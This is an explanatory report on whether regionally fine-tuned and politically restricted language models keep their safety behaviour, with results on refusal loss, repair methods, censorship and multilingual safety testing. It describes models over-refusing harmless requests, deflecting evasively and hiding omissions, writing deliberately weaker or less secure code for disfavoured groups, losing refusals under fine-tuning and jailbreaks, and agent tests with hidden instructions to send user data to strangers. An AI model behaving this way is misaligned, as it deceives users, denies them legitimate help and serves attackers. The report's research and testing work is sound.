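A company that adapts a model normally checks that it still works, often with a test of general knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues ran a short version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, on every model. In Gemma-3-1B, harmful compliance rose along with the exam score. In Llama-3.2-1B it rose as the score fell, and in several other models it generally fell while the score held steady or improved. A company therefore couldn't have used the exam score to tell whether a given version had become more or less safe.

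This is less surprising if the model keeps its knowledge, including its ability to recognise harm, and loses only its tendency to refuse. A multiple-choice exam cannot detect that loss because it contains nothing the model should refuse.

How well a model does the task it was tuned for is no better a guide to its safety. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya to summarise news in one sentence. Its summaries became much closer to the reference summaries, partly because they were shorter. But the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that were flagged rose by 4.5 percentage points. A regional model could likewise pass every language test its buyer sets and still be less safe than the original.

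### Larger models and commercial tuning services

The multilingual experiment used small models and strong training. Engineers usually multiply a LoRA adapter's *BA* by a scaling factor before adding it to the original weights, and Hawkins and colleagues mostly used a factor of eight. At that setting, Portuguese tuning raised Gemma-3-1B's harmful compliance in English from 30.2 to 72.0 per cent. With a factor of two, the English rate rose only to 36.8 per cent, but the Portuguese rate still rose from 17.7 to 42.5 per cent. The lower factor therefore removed most of the damage in English but much less of it in Portuguese, the language that users of the adapted model would speak.

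The test also used only single requests. It did not cover long conversations, agents that take actions, or the other core safety properties, such as whether the model still gives correct advice about a poisoning.

Hawkins and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using English and Hindi data and the gentler setting. Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant in English, more so after English tuning than after Hindi tuning. The two Qwen models became less compliant, by amounts that depended on the language. The effect persists at these sizes, but two languages and three models are too few to establish how it changes as models grow.

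The English experiments included larger models. Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rose from 2 per cent to between 13 and 22 per cent after training on general instructions, a smaller increase than in most of the smaller models. Their Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters also became more compliant, whereas Qwen models of the same sizes became less compliant in the multilingual study. The two teams used different requests and training data, and their Qwen models had very different compliance rates before training. Neither study shows that any one model family is safe to adapt.

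There is little public evidence on frontier models, and it is old. Besides the GPT-3.5 result, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* mentions a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, but those examples were designed for that purpose. No one appears to have published a multilingual test of harmless fine-tuning on a current frontier model.

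Outsiders are also losing the ability to run such an experiment on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists only models from the GPT-4.1 series, which is several generations old. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Google still lets customers tune a recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, so outside researchers could run the experiment on that model.

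A national version of ChatGPT would differ from all these cases because OpenAI would do the tuning itself, with access to its own safety data, and could repeat as much of the original safety training as it liked. That should make serious damage less likely, but at present only OpenAI can measure how well it works for a particular version.

### Mixing refusals into the training data

The simplest repair is to include some refusals among the regional examples, so that the model is still trained to refuse. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested an inexpensive four-step version of this outside English in 2026.

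1. Before any fine-tuning, give the original model a few dozen harmful requests in each training language. They used 72 in total, none of which appeared in the later tests.
2. Keep the answers that a safety classifier labels as both safe and a refusal. This left 47, of which 18 were in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese.
3. Add five copies of each to the 1,800 harmless examples, so that refusals make up roughly one example in nine.
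4. Fine-tune as usual.

The model's own refusals serve as the safety examples, so nobody has to write new ones. On a laptop, adding these examples lengthened a 75-minute training run by about six minutes.

The next table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning and with SafeGrad, a method that restricts the training itself. The figures are percentages, and those for the fine-tuned versions are averages of two training runs.

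| Version of Tiny Aya | Harmful Korean requests with a flagged answer | Harmless Korean requests refused | Harmless English requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Mixed-in refusals, five copies | 6.2 | 10.6 | 15.0 |

Mixing brought the flagged share almost back to its original level in Korean and below it in Chinese. But it also increased over-refusal. In English, the repaired model refused 15 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, up from 9.6 per cent. A student or a patient could therefore be denied information that the original model would have given.

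There are two reasons to be cautious about the gain. First, the 47 refusals used harmful requests from the same collection as the main test, though not the same requests, but mixing still removed most of the Korean rise on a second test from another source. Second, and more seriously, nobody read the repaired model's answers. The classifier may favor explicit refusal phrases, which the mixed-in examples teach. In Swahili, which the training data did not include, the classifier was too unreliable to show whether the repair had worked.

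Better refusals might make the repair last longer. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called NEST, which replaces the stock refusals in the training data with a model's explanations of how and why each request is harmful. They trained Llama-3-8B on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with these explanations, then on 10,000 more harmless instructions with no safety examples. After this, 61 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were harmful, against 80 per cent for a version trained on stock refusals. NEST did not noticeably increase over-refusal compared with stock refusals. However, the NEST model was still unsafe, and the experiments used English data.

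A developer can also try to prevent the damage by removing risky examples before training, as *DataShield* does. Its tests used Alpaca and a similar English dataset. Good training text is scarce in small languages, so developers may be reluctant to discard any of it.

### Constraining the weight update

Other methods leave the examples alone and restrict how they may change the weights. At every step of training, software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. *SafeGrad* (2025) calculates two. One, *g*, comes from the regional examples, and the other, *s*, from a small set of safety examples. If *g* · *s*, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is negative, learning the regional examples would undo some of the safety behaviour. The method then replaces *g* with

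*g* − (*g* · *s* / *s* · *s*) *s*

which removes the part of *g* that works against *s* and keeps the rest. With only two weights, suppose *g* is (3, −2) and *s* is (0, 1). Their product is −2, so the two conflict, and the corrected *g* is (3, 0). The model still learns what it can from the first weight but no longer moves the second one in the unsafe direction.

SafeGrad calculates *s* by comparing the probabilities that the original and tuned models give to every possible next token. This provides much more information from each example than checking only whether the model produces the right refusal.

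In the test by Nikkumbh and colleagues, SafeGrad used the same 47 refusals and removed about two-thirds of the rise in flagged Korean answers, without detectably increasing over-refusal in English. But on a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, the version trained with SafeGrad refused between 22 and 25 per cent of the harmless English requests, against 9.6 per cent for the original. The side effects of a repair apparently have to be measured again for each model.

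Several newer methods identify in advance which changes to the weights would harm safety. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that safety gradients occupy a small number of directions, while the gradients for useful tasks spread over many. Developers could therefore block changes that conflict with those few directions and leave the model free to learn everything else. They report that this recovers nearly all of the original safety behaviour without hurting performance on the new task. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for leaving the direction that earlier safety training took, and report up to 7.6 per cent less harmful behaviour.

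Researchers disagree about whether safety is separate enough for this to work. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and harmful and harmless requests activated overlapping parts of the model. They conclude that methods relying on separate safety directions face fundamental limits.

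Both findings could be true if safety examples all push the weights in much the same direction and the model also relies on that direction for other things. A constraint would then protect refusals, as the experiments show, but interfere with something else, such as answering harmless questions that sound dangerous or learning some of the new material. That is a good reason to judge these methods by their side effects as well as the refusals they save.

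### Patching a model afterwards

A ministry or company that receives a model fine-tuned by someone else may have neither the training data nor the means to start again, and would then need a repair that works on the finished weights. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes training the model again, very briefly, on a single refusal. It argues that this can work because one general refusal pushes the weights in almost the same direction as a batch of safety examples.

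Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, repair safety without further training. They calculate a safety direction from the original model, much as in the multilingual study, and turn it into a small adapter that anyone can attach to models derived from the same original and detach if it causes trouble. They tested it on publicly available models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, whose safety scores were on average 4.9 points below the original's. The adapter raised the scores by about 8.5 points, to above the original level, with little change in over-refusal or general ability.

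The average fall overstates the harm done by fine-tuning, because the group included the raw pretrained model, which never had the original's post-training. Excluding that model, the fall is about 3 points. The Russian-language descendant Vikhr-Instruct scored 6 points higher than the original on safety before any patch, another sign that adaptation can strengthen or weaken refusals. The patch worked less well on descendants of a Qwen model, where gains in safety came with larger increases in over-refusal and larger losses in general ability. The benchmarks were mainly in English, so the scores are weak evidence of how the patch would work in Russian.

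Nikkumbh and colleagues tried something similar in Korean, adding the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned Tiny Aya while it was answering. On a sample of 80 requests, the share of flagged answers fell from 21.2 to 1.2 per cent, but the model then refused a quarter of harmless requests. The probes described earlier suggest a reason, since in the original models that Cao and colleagues studied, the signal just before the answer already marked 47 to 83 per cent of harmless but alarming-sounding requests as harmful. Strengthening that signal makes a model refuse more requests that resemble harmful ones, including questions from people who need help.

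Most of these repairs have been tested only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of safety in languages with little training data and describes some promising methods. One edits a small set of weights so that harmful requests in other languages produce internal states closer to those that trigger refusals in English. It reduced successful attacks across eight languages with little loss of reasoning ability. Another copies the layers most important for safety from a well-aligned model into one specialised in a local language.

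Repairs in other languages can also make models less safe. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers trained multilingual models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, and jailbreaks became up to 16.6 points more successful until the researchers filtered out the ambiguous refusals. Developers also commonly merge an adapted model's weights with the original's to preserve what the original could do. *BYOL* (2026), a project for adding low-resource languages to existing models, found that merging helps to keep safety behaviour learned in English but is unlikely to guarantee it in other languages. It recommends new safety examples from the communities that speak those languages. For many low-resource languages, developers have neither enough refusals to mix into the training data nor a classifier good enough to check whether a repair has worked.

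## Political restrictions required by local law

Some local rules limit what a model may talk about. China, for example, requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A developer adapting a model to such a rule has to add refusals without disturbing the existing ones or making the model worse at unrelated work.

No developer appears to have published a test of whether a frontier model keeps its safety behaviour after being adapted to political restrictions required by local law. The closest evidence comes from Chinese models, which were built under such restrictions from the start, and from versions of them that other companies modified to remove the restrictions.

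### Telling a political refusal from a safety refusal

Safety training and censorship look the same to a user, since the model says it can't help in either case. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, point out that the two also share a technical aim, which is to stop a model from producing what its trainer does not want. Whether people call this safety or censorship depends on their values.

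Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, propose a way to distinguish censorship from refusals based on harm. They reduce a politically sensitive request to its topics and ask the model whether it can answer questions about them. If the model still refuses, the harm in the original request cannot be the reason, so they count the refusal as censorship. Most of the seven models they tested censored to some extent by this measure. The method detects only outright refusals, not answers that omit or slant facts.

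A political refusal does not in itself breach any of the five core safety properties. For example, a model can decline to discuss an election and still refuse to help with a nerve agent. The refusal becomes a safety problem if the model hides what it has left out, withholds urgent information, or changes behaviour unrelated to politics.

### The same request in three places

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests from an imaginary citizen about 18 policies, such as the minimum wage, pension reform and rules on online speech. Each request came in three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, which differed only in the names of two cities and the government. Half the requests asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition, strike or protest, and the rest asked for help with a solitary task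 such as writing an opinion piece. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. All the requests were for help with lawful, peaceful activities.

They sent these requests to ten models. Four came from American developers (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small models with downloadable weights.

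The Chinese group refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set abroad and 28.5 per cent of those set in a fictional place. Kimi offered a practical plan for organising a petition in Canada, but when the same request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The next table gives refusal rates in English, in per cent. The last column is the refusal rate for requests to organise people minus the rate for requests to express a view, in percentage points.

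| Model or group | Set in China | Set abroad | Extra refusals for organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6 | 61.1 | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 | 12.5 | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 11.1 | +19 |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | +27 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | +15 |
| Two small open models | 36.8 | 22.2 | +43 |

Two AI reviewers judged whether each answer was a refusal. Their judgments closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480 answers.

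### Organising and criticising

The comparison between organising and criticising comes from earlier research on Chinese social media. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead people to act together. Rulers can use criticism to see where officials are failing, but a crowd can threaten their rule.

The Chinese models partly followed this pattern. They refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise and 32.6 per cent of requests to express a view. They refused even 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government. For non-political events such as a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points. These figures are averages, however, and results differed widely between companies. DeepSeek did not show the pattern.

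The models were also less selective than the human censors. They refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. To test whether the models could tell criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four models labelled criticism-only requests correctly 95 per cent of the time. Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organising people in China.

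So at least three of the models can recognise the distinction but often do not act on it. One plausible reason is that a company risks punishment if its model answers too much but faces little consequence if it refuses too much. A developer adapting a frontier model to a vaguely worded speech law would have the same incentive, so its variant might refuse far more than the law requires.

### From refusal to deflection

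When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was nearly the same, but the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to under 20. This was partly because the models more often avoided helping without openly refusing. In Chinese, 23 per cent of their answers to political requests sidestepped the task, for instance by hedging heavily or steering the user towards official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. If these answers count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese widens to 32 points.

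Deflection is worse for users than an open refusal in one respect, because it hides the omission. OpenAI's promise to mark legal omissions in its consumer products addresses this problem, but a variant that learned to deflect in training might not mark them.

### Strictness and resistance to tricks

Liu and colleagues tested whether models that refuse often are also hard to misuse. They used 144 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election or persecuting an ethnic group. Refusing such requests is a core safety property. Whenever a model refused, an automated attacker made up to 64 attempts to get the same help.

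Across all the models, how often a model refused was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals held up against the attacker. In English, the attacker overcame 74.5 per cent of the Chinese models' refusals and 40.7 per cent of the American models'. The American figures ranged from 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.4 per cent for GPT-4o, a much older model. These results are preliminary, but they are a good reason not to accept a high refusal rate as evidence that a politically restricted variant is safe.

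The political limits did not seem to have displaced ordinary safety behaviour on plain requests. All four Chinese models refused all 58 harmful requests on non-political subjects such as hacking and illegal goods, while the American models refused 94 per cent. The requests came from a public collection dating from 2023, so developers have had ample time to train on them.

### Why comparing countries cannot show that the law is the cause

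Developers in the two countries work under different laws, but they also chose different training data, designs and post-training methods. Any of these choices could affect political refusals, so the difference in law doesn't establish that Chinese law made the Chinese models refuse.

The comparison also includes only eight models. In a separate set of harmful requests, the Chinese group refused political ones more often than the American group did, and this gap was 18 points larger than the gap for non-political requests. Liu and colleagues then calculated the same difference for all 70 ways of dividing the models into two groups of four. About a quarter of the divisions produced a difference at least as large, so the observed one could easily be due to chance. It disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

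Changing only the place name in a request is a much stronger test, because it compares each model with itself. A model that was merely cautious would refuse requests about Canada as often as the same requests about China. The test shows that mentioning China affects refusals, but not why. Developers may have trained the models to obey the law, ordinary safety training may have also made them refuse political requests, or their training data may have included state media that shaped their responses. The American models also refused requests about China more often than the same requests about other places, so a model can develop some of this tendency without a Chinese developer.

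To isolate the effect of a law, researchers would need two versions of the same model that differ only in whether the developer adapted them to that law. A regional variant and its original would be such a pair, if the developer let outsiders test both.

### How far a restriction travels

When people copy a model's weights, they also copy any restriction trained into them, even if they use the model in products in countries with no such law. A serving filter affects only the service that runs it. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the companies' own platforms as refusals, so their experiment cannot distinguish filtering from restrictions in the weights.

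At least one Chinese restriction is in a model's weights. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran DeepSeek-R1 from its downloadable weights, without DeepSeek's app or filters, and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The model refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It often planned the whole program in its written reasoning before refusing. Western models almost always wrote the code.

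This matters beyond China because developers around the world build on Chinese models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face over the past year. The US government has begun to treat products built on Chinese models as a risk for that reason alone. In October 2026 it told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with them, according to the Associated Press's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

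Political restrictions that a developer trains into a frontier model's weights for one government could spread in the same way if the developer later reuses those weights.

### Removing the political limits from DeepSeek R1

If political limits and safety behaviour are separate, it should be possible to remove the limits and keep the safety behaviour. In 2025, two American companies tried to remove the limits from DeepSeek R1. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, trained the model to answer questions that it had previously avoided or answered with official statements, and released the result as R1 1776. Microsoft then made its own version, MAI-DS-R1.

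*Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft fine-tuned R1 on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics and 110,000 examples of safe behaviour, including refusals. Microsoft then tested the resulting model, MAI-DS-R1, on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. It answered 99.3 per cent of them, R1 1776 answered 99.1 per cent, and the original R1 answered less than half. When asked about the pros and cons of population control, for instance, R1 praised the Chinese government, while the other two models listed pros and cons.

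To test safety, the Microsoft team used 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content at most half as often as either R1 or R1 1776. A model can therefore lose its political restrictions and become safer at the same time.

But the test cannot isolate the effect of removing the limits, because Microsoft added many safety examples in the same round of training. Those examples may have repaired damage from the political retraining, or there may have been no damage to repair. HarmBench also includes copyright requests, so some of the improvement may have come from behaviour such as declining to print song lyrics. In one published example, MAI-DS-R1 first refused to explain how to steal cars, then described the weak points of several car models anyway.

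R1 1776 comes closer to a test of removal alone, but its public description, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, covers only censorship, maths and reasoning. Perplexity found that the model's maths had not suffered. However, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft's description of its own model, reports that R1 1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a set of maths problems in Chinese. The retraining may therefore have damaged the model's maths in Chinese.

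A developer making a regional variant would usually add limits, and the one relevant experiment suggests that this is difficult. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse harmful political requests while still answering ordinary ones. The version that gave the fewest harmful responses had also learned to over-refuse on other subjects, rejecting 74 per cent of the safe requests in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless.

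### Political words and insecure code

Political limits could also affect work that nobody meant to restrict. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks and added a phrase to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as a bank based in Taiwan or a group run by Uyghurs. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, including one with no added phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also scored, the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

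DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Falun Gong and Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure, although they had nothing to do with the task.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to sabotage anyone. It tentatively suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. Political training may have led the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and so to do worse work for them. A simpler possibility is that the model comes close to refusing and then makes a low-effort attempt. Measurement problems could also explain part of the effect, since the judge made mistakes and the Tibet figure is a striking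 result picked from 120 phrases.

One attempt to repeat the finding failed. gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches by researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. They saw no noticeable difference with any approach, including one that checked the code with conventional software instead of an AI judge. These results are limited evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. The closest copy of the experiment had only 100 answers per phrase, too few to detect a rise from 19 to 27 per cent reliably. In one test, the researchers rated 85 per cent of the code vulnerable before adding any political phrase, so they cannot have been measuring quite what CrowdStrike measured. They also note that they lacked a background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details.

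Two companies have since reported similar effects in newer models. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with an American one. Three of the Chinese models, but not the American one, wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one of the three produced 130 per cent more vulnerabilities. However, the models refused so often that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. The report also states that the Chinese models always refused tasks directed against China while accepting matching tasks directed against Russia, but its chart shows no refusal rate above 80 per cent.

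One of its examples supports the half-hearted explanation. The model MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence software, cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, and wrote the software anyway, with more faults than usual. That rule was an ordinary safety rule, not a political one. If the explanation is right, any restriction that a model applies inconsistently could lower the quality of its work.

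The other company, Hirundo, asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build an app for a defence contractor, changing only one word to make the contractor either US or Chinese. Attacks succeeded on 70 per cent of the American contractor's apps and 59 per cent of the Chinese one's, according to the Japanese news report *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」* (三村, 2026). Hirundo then removed the model's political alignment. Luria said the gap disappeared and the model still built working apps on ten other tasks as often as before. This is the most direct evidence that political training causes the gap, though it comes from one model and from a company that sells modified models.

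CrowdStrike and Booz Allen also have commercial interests in the subject, and independent researchers have not yet reproduced any of these results. The possibility is still serious enough to test for. Ordinary tests of coding ability would miss it because they do not identify the customer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warned in November that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave.

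### Is obeying such a law a safety failure?

People who regard complying with these restrictions as a failure can argue that harm to users does not depend on what the law permits. A government that bans discussion of its own mistakes protects itself and harms people who need to know about an epidemic or a crackdown. The experiments strengthen this case, because refusing to help organise a lawful petition in support of the government does not protect the user from anything.

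Others see compliance with these laws as respect for local authority. Every country restricts some speech, and the censored posts that Yadav and colleagues used came from Germany, France and India as well as Russia and Turkey. Germany bans Holocaust denial, and few people would want an American company to overrule that ban because the United States has none. On this view, an unelected company should not decide which national laws deserve to be obeyed. The argument is strongest where citizens can change the law, and much weaker where the law forbids them to criticise it.

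Companies may see compliance as a condition of entering a market. Most people use a chatbot for homework, health questions or work, and a model that avoids a few subjects can still help with these. If the developer stays out of the country, users may end up with a local model that has the same limits and weaker safeguards. This is a strong argument for complying if the limits stay within those few subjects. But the Chinese models refused a good deal of harmless criticism, and a company that has accepted one demand may find it harder to reject the next.

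Much of the disagreement is about how the developer complies. If the model refuses openly, its core safety properties stay largely intact, provided that the filter enforcing the refusal covers only what the law names and users can still get urgent information. Training a model to give evasive answers undermines those properties, because it deceives users whether or not the law requires it.

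## Testing whether a variant has kept its safety

A retention test compares how the original model and the regional variant answer the same requests. It shows how much the variant's safety behaviour has changed and in which direction. No such test of a regional frontier model appears to be public, but government institutes and researchers have worked out most of the methods on other models.

### What a retention test compares

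The test needs at least four sets of results, because the original and the variant must each be tested in English and in the local language. The two versions should then be compared within each language. Suppose the original complies with 4 per cent of harmful requests in English and 12 per cent in Khmer, and the variant also complies with 12 per cent in Khmer. The adaptation has not increased harmful compliance in Khmer, but comparing the variant's Khmer result with the original's English result would suggest that it had. A variant can be no worse than the original and still comply too often, so a buyer may also want an absolute limit. The English results are needed because tuning in one language can change refusals in another, as Hawkins and colleagues found.

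Testers should ask both the original model and the variant about the same harms, making some requests plainly and disguising others. They should also include urgent questions about matters such as poisoning, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, or the test will miss over-refusal. Graders should not know which version gave each answer.

Testers should run a variant with everything that will surround it in use, including its system prompt. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its claude.ai system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026) tried four system prompts on 36 biology requests. Across those prompts, the refusal rate varied by at most 6.7 percentage points in Anthropic's models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points in the others, mostly because one prompt stressed safety restrictions. A national variant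 will usually have its own system prompt, so a test without it may not show how the variant behaves in use.

Filters can matter just as much. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the two products are the same model, but Fable has added classifiers. When the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused a request, an older model could answer in its place, and independent testers scored these cases differently, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Anyone running a retention test has to decide beforehand how to score these cases, and has to record which model produced each answer.

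A second run with the filters off shows what protection would remain if somebody copied the weights, and whether a good result comes from the model or the software around it.

### A joint exercise in ten languages

The closest thing to a shared method comes from an international network of government institutes that test advanced AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise from early 2025 that most members joined. The exercise covered two original models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and did not include variants, but testing whether a variant has kept its safety would involve the same problems of translation and grading.

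The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages. Native speakers and a third AI model both graded the answers.

Human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The published results don't show which model got which score. Other languages usually scored a little lower than English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the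 other. Testers therefore can't assume that a model will be at its safest in English.

The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The rate was between 6 and 9 per cent in Farsi, French and Korean, and no more than 5 per cent in the other four languages, including English. Most often, the automated grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also made plainer mistakes, as in a French test where a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012", and the automated grader recorded a successful defence.

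Such errors can hide a real change. If a grader misses a third of the harmful answers from both versions, a 3-point rise in harmful compliance will look like a 2-point rise. A less safe variant can even look safer if it has learned a more courteous style and warns users more often before helping them. People who speak the language therefore need to grade a sample of answers from both versions.

Researchers have often skipped this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mentioned automated graders, but only 33 used them on several languages or on languages with little data. Many of the 33 relied on a single grader, and the review found that researchers tended to trust such graders too much.

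### When a translated prompt loses its meaning

Canada's institute, which handled the Cantonese prompts, translated them into Hong Kong Cantonese but graded the answers for Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. One prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem's Canadian copyright had expired at the start of 2016, fifty years after Eliot's death, so the prompt no longer described a violation. A grader following the original instructions would have penalised a model for helping with something legal and rewarded it for refusing.

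This problem is especially likely with regional variants, because differences in law are one reason for making them. Before testers use a translated prompt, someone who knows the country should confirm that the request is still harmful there. Requests for help with a nerve agent are harmful in every country, but prompts about copyright, gambling or insults may not be.

The models' answers also caused problems. Neither model officially supported Cantonese, and one answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Another prompt, given in English and Farsi, asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns. The English answer advised avoiding contact and telling the authorities, the Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbour directly, and the automated grader accepted both.

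A retention test can avoid much of the translation problem because it compares two versions of a model in one language. Local people can write the prompts from scratch, with local names, slang and institutions, as long as both versions receive the same prompts. Testing whether a model is safer in English than in Farsi, by contrast, requires matching prompts in the two languages.

### Testing agents in several languages

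In July 2025 the network ran another exercise, this time on agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes tested two models on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and simulated tools for jobs such as reading files or sending messages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. A third group was innocent but left room for a careless mistake, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contained a password.

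The agents did much worse than the chat models had. One passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14 and 35 per cent. English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of the stronger model's results, and no language was consistently safer across the risks.

Some of these failures were not unsafe acts, because an agent also failed an innocent task if it refused or couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of innocent tasks broke down during execution. An agent could also fail because translators had changed a name in the task but not in the tool. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, found that seven agents scored between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower on ordinary tasks when they worked outside English, mainly because they managed their tools less well. A tester who sees a variant's pass rate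 fall therefore has to separate harmful actions from refusals and incompetence.

Agents were also harder to grade. One automated grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. For example, an agent might begin a malicious task and then stop to ask a question. People counted this as partial compliance, while some automated graders passed it because the agent had not finished.

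Few institutes have run such tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the network's three published exercises, including a pilot in November 2024, and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and graded the Kiswahili answers, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. A government in that position could say how its national variant should behave but would depend on the developer or another country's institute to find out whether it does. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise. The network has since completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

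### Everyday Iraqi words refused as a cyber threat

A model can pass its tests in a country's official language but fail in the language people speak at home. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) presents an Iraqi national benchmark that native speakers wrote from scratch, with separate tracks for Iraqi Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Claude Fable 5, one of the 27 models tested, refused 6 of the 50 comprehension questions in Iraqi Arabic and none of the questions in standard Arabic.

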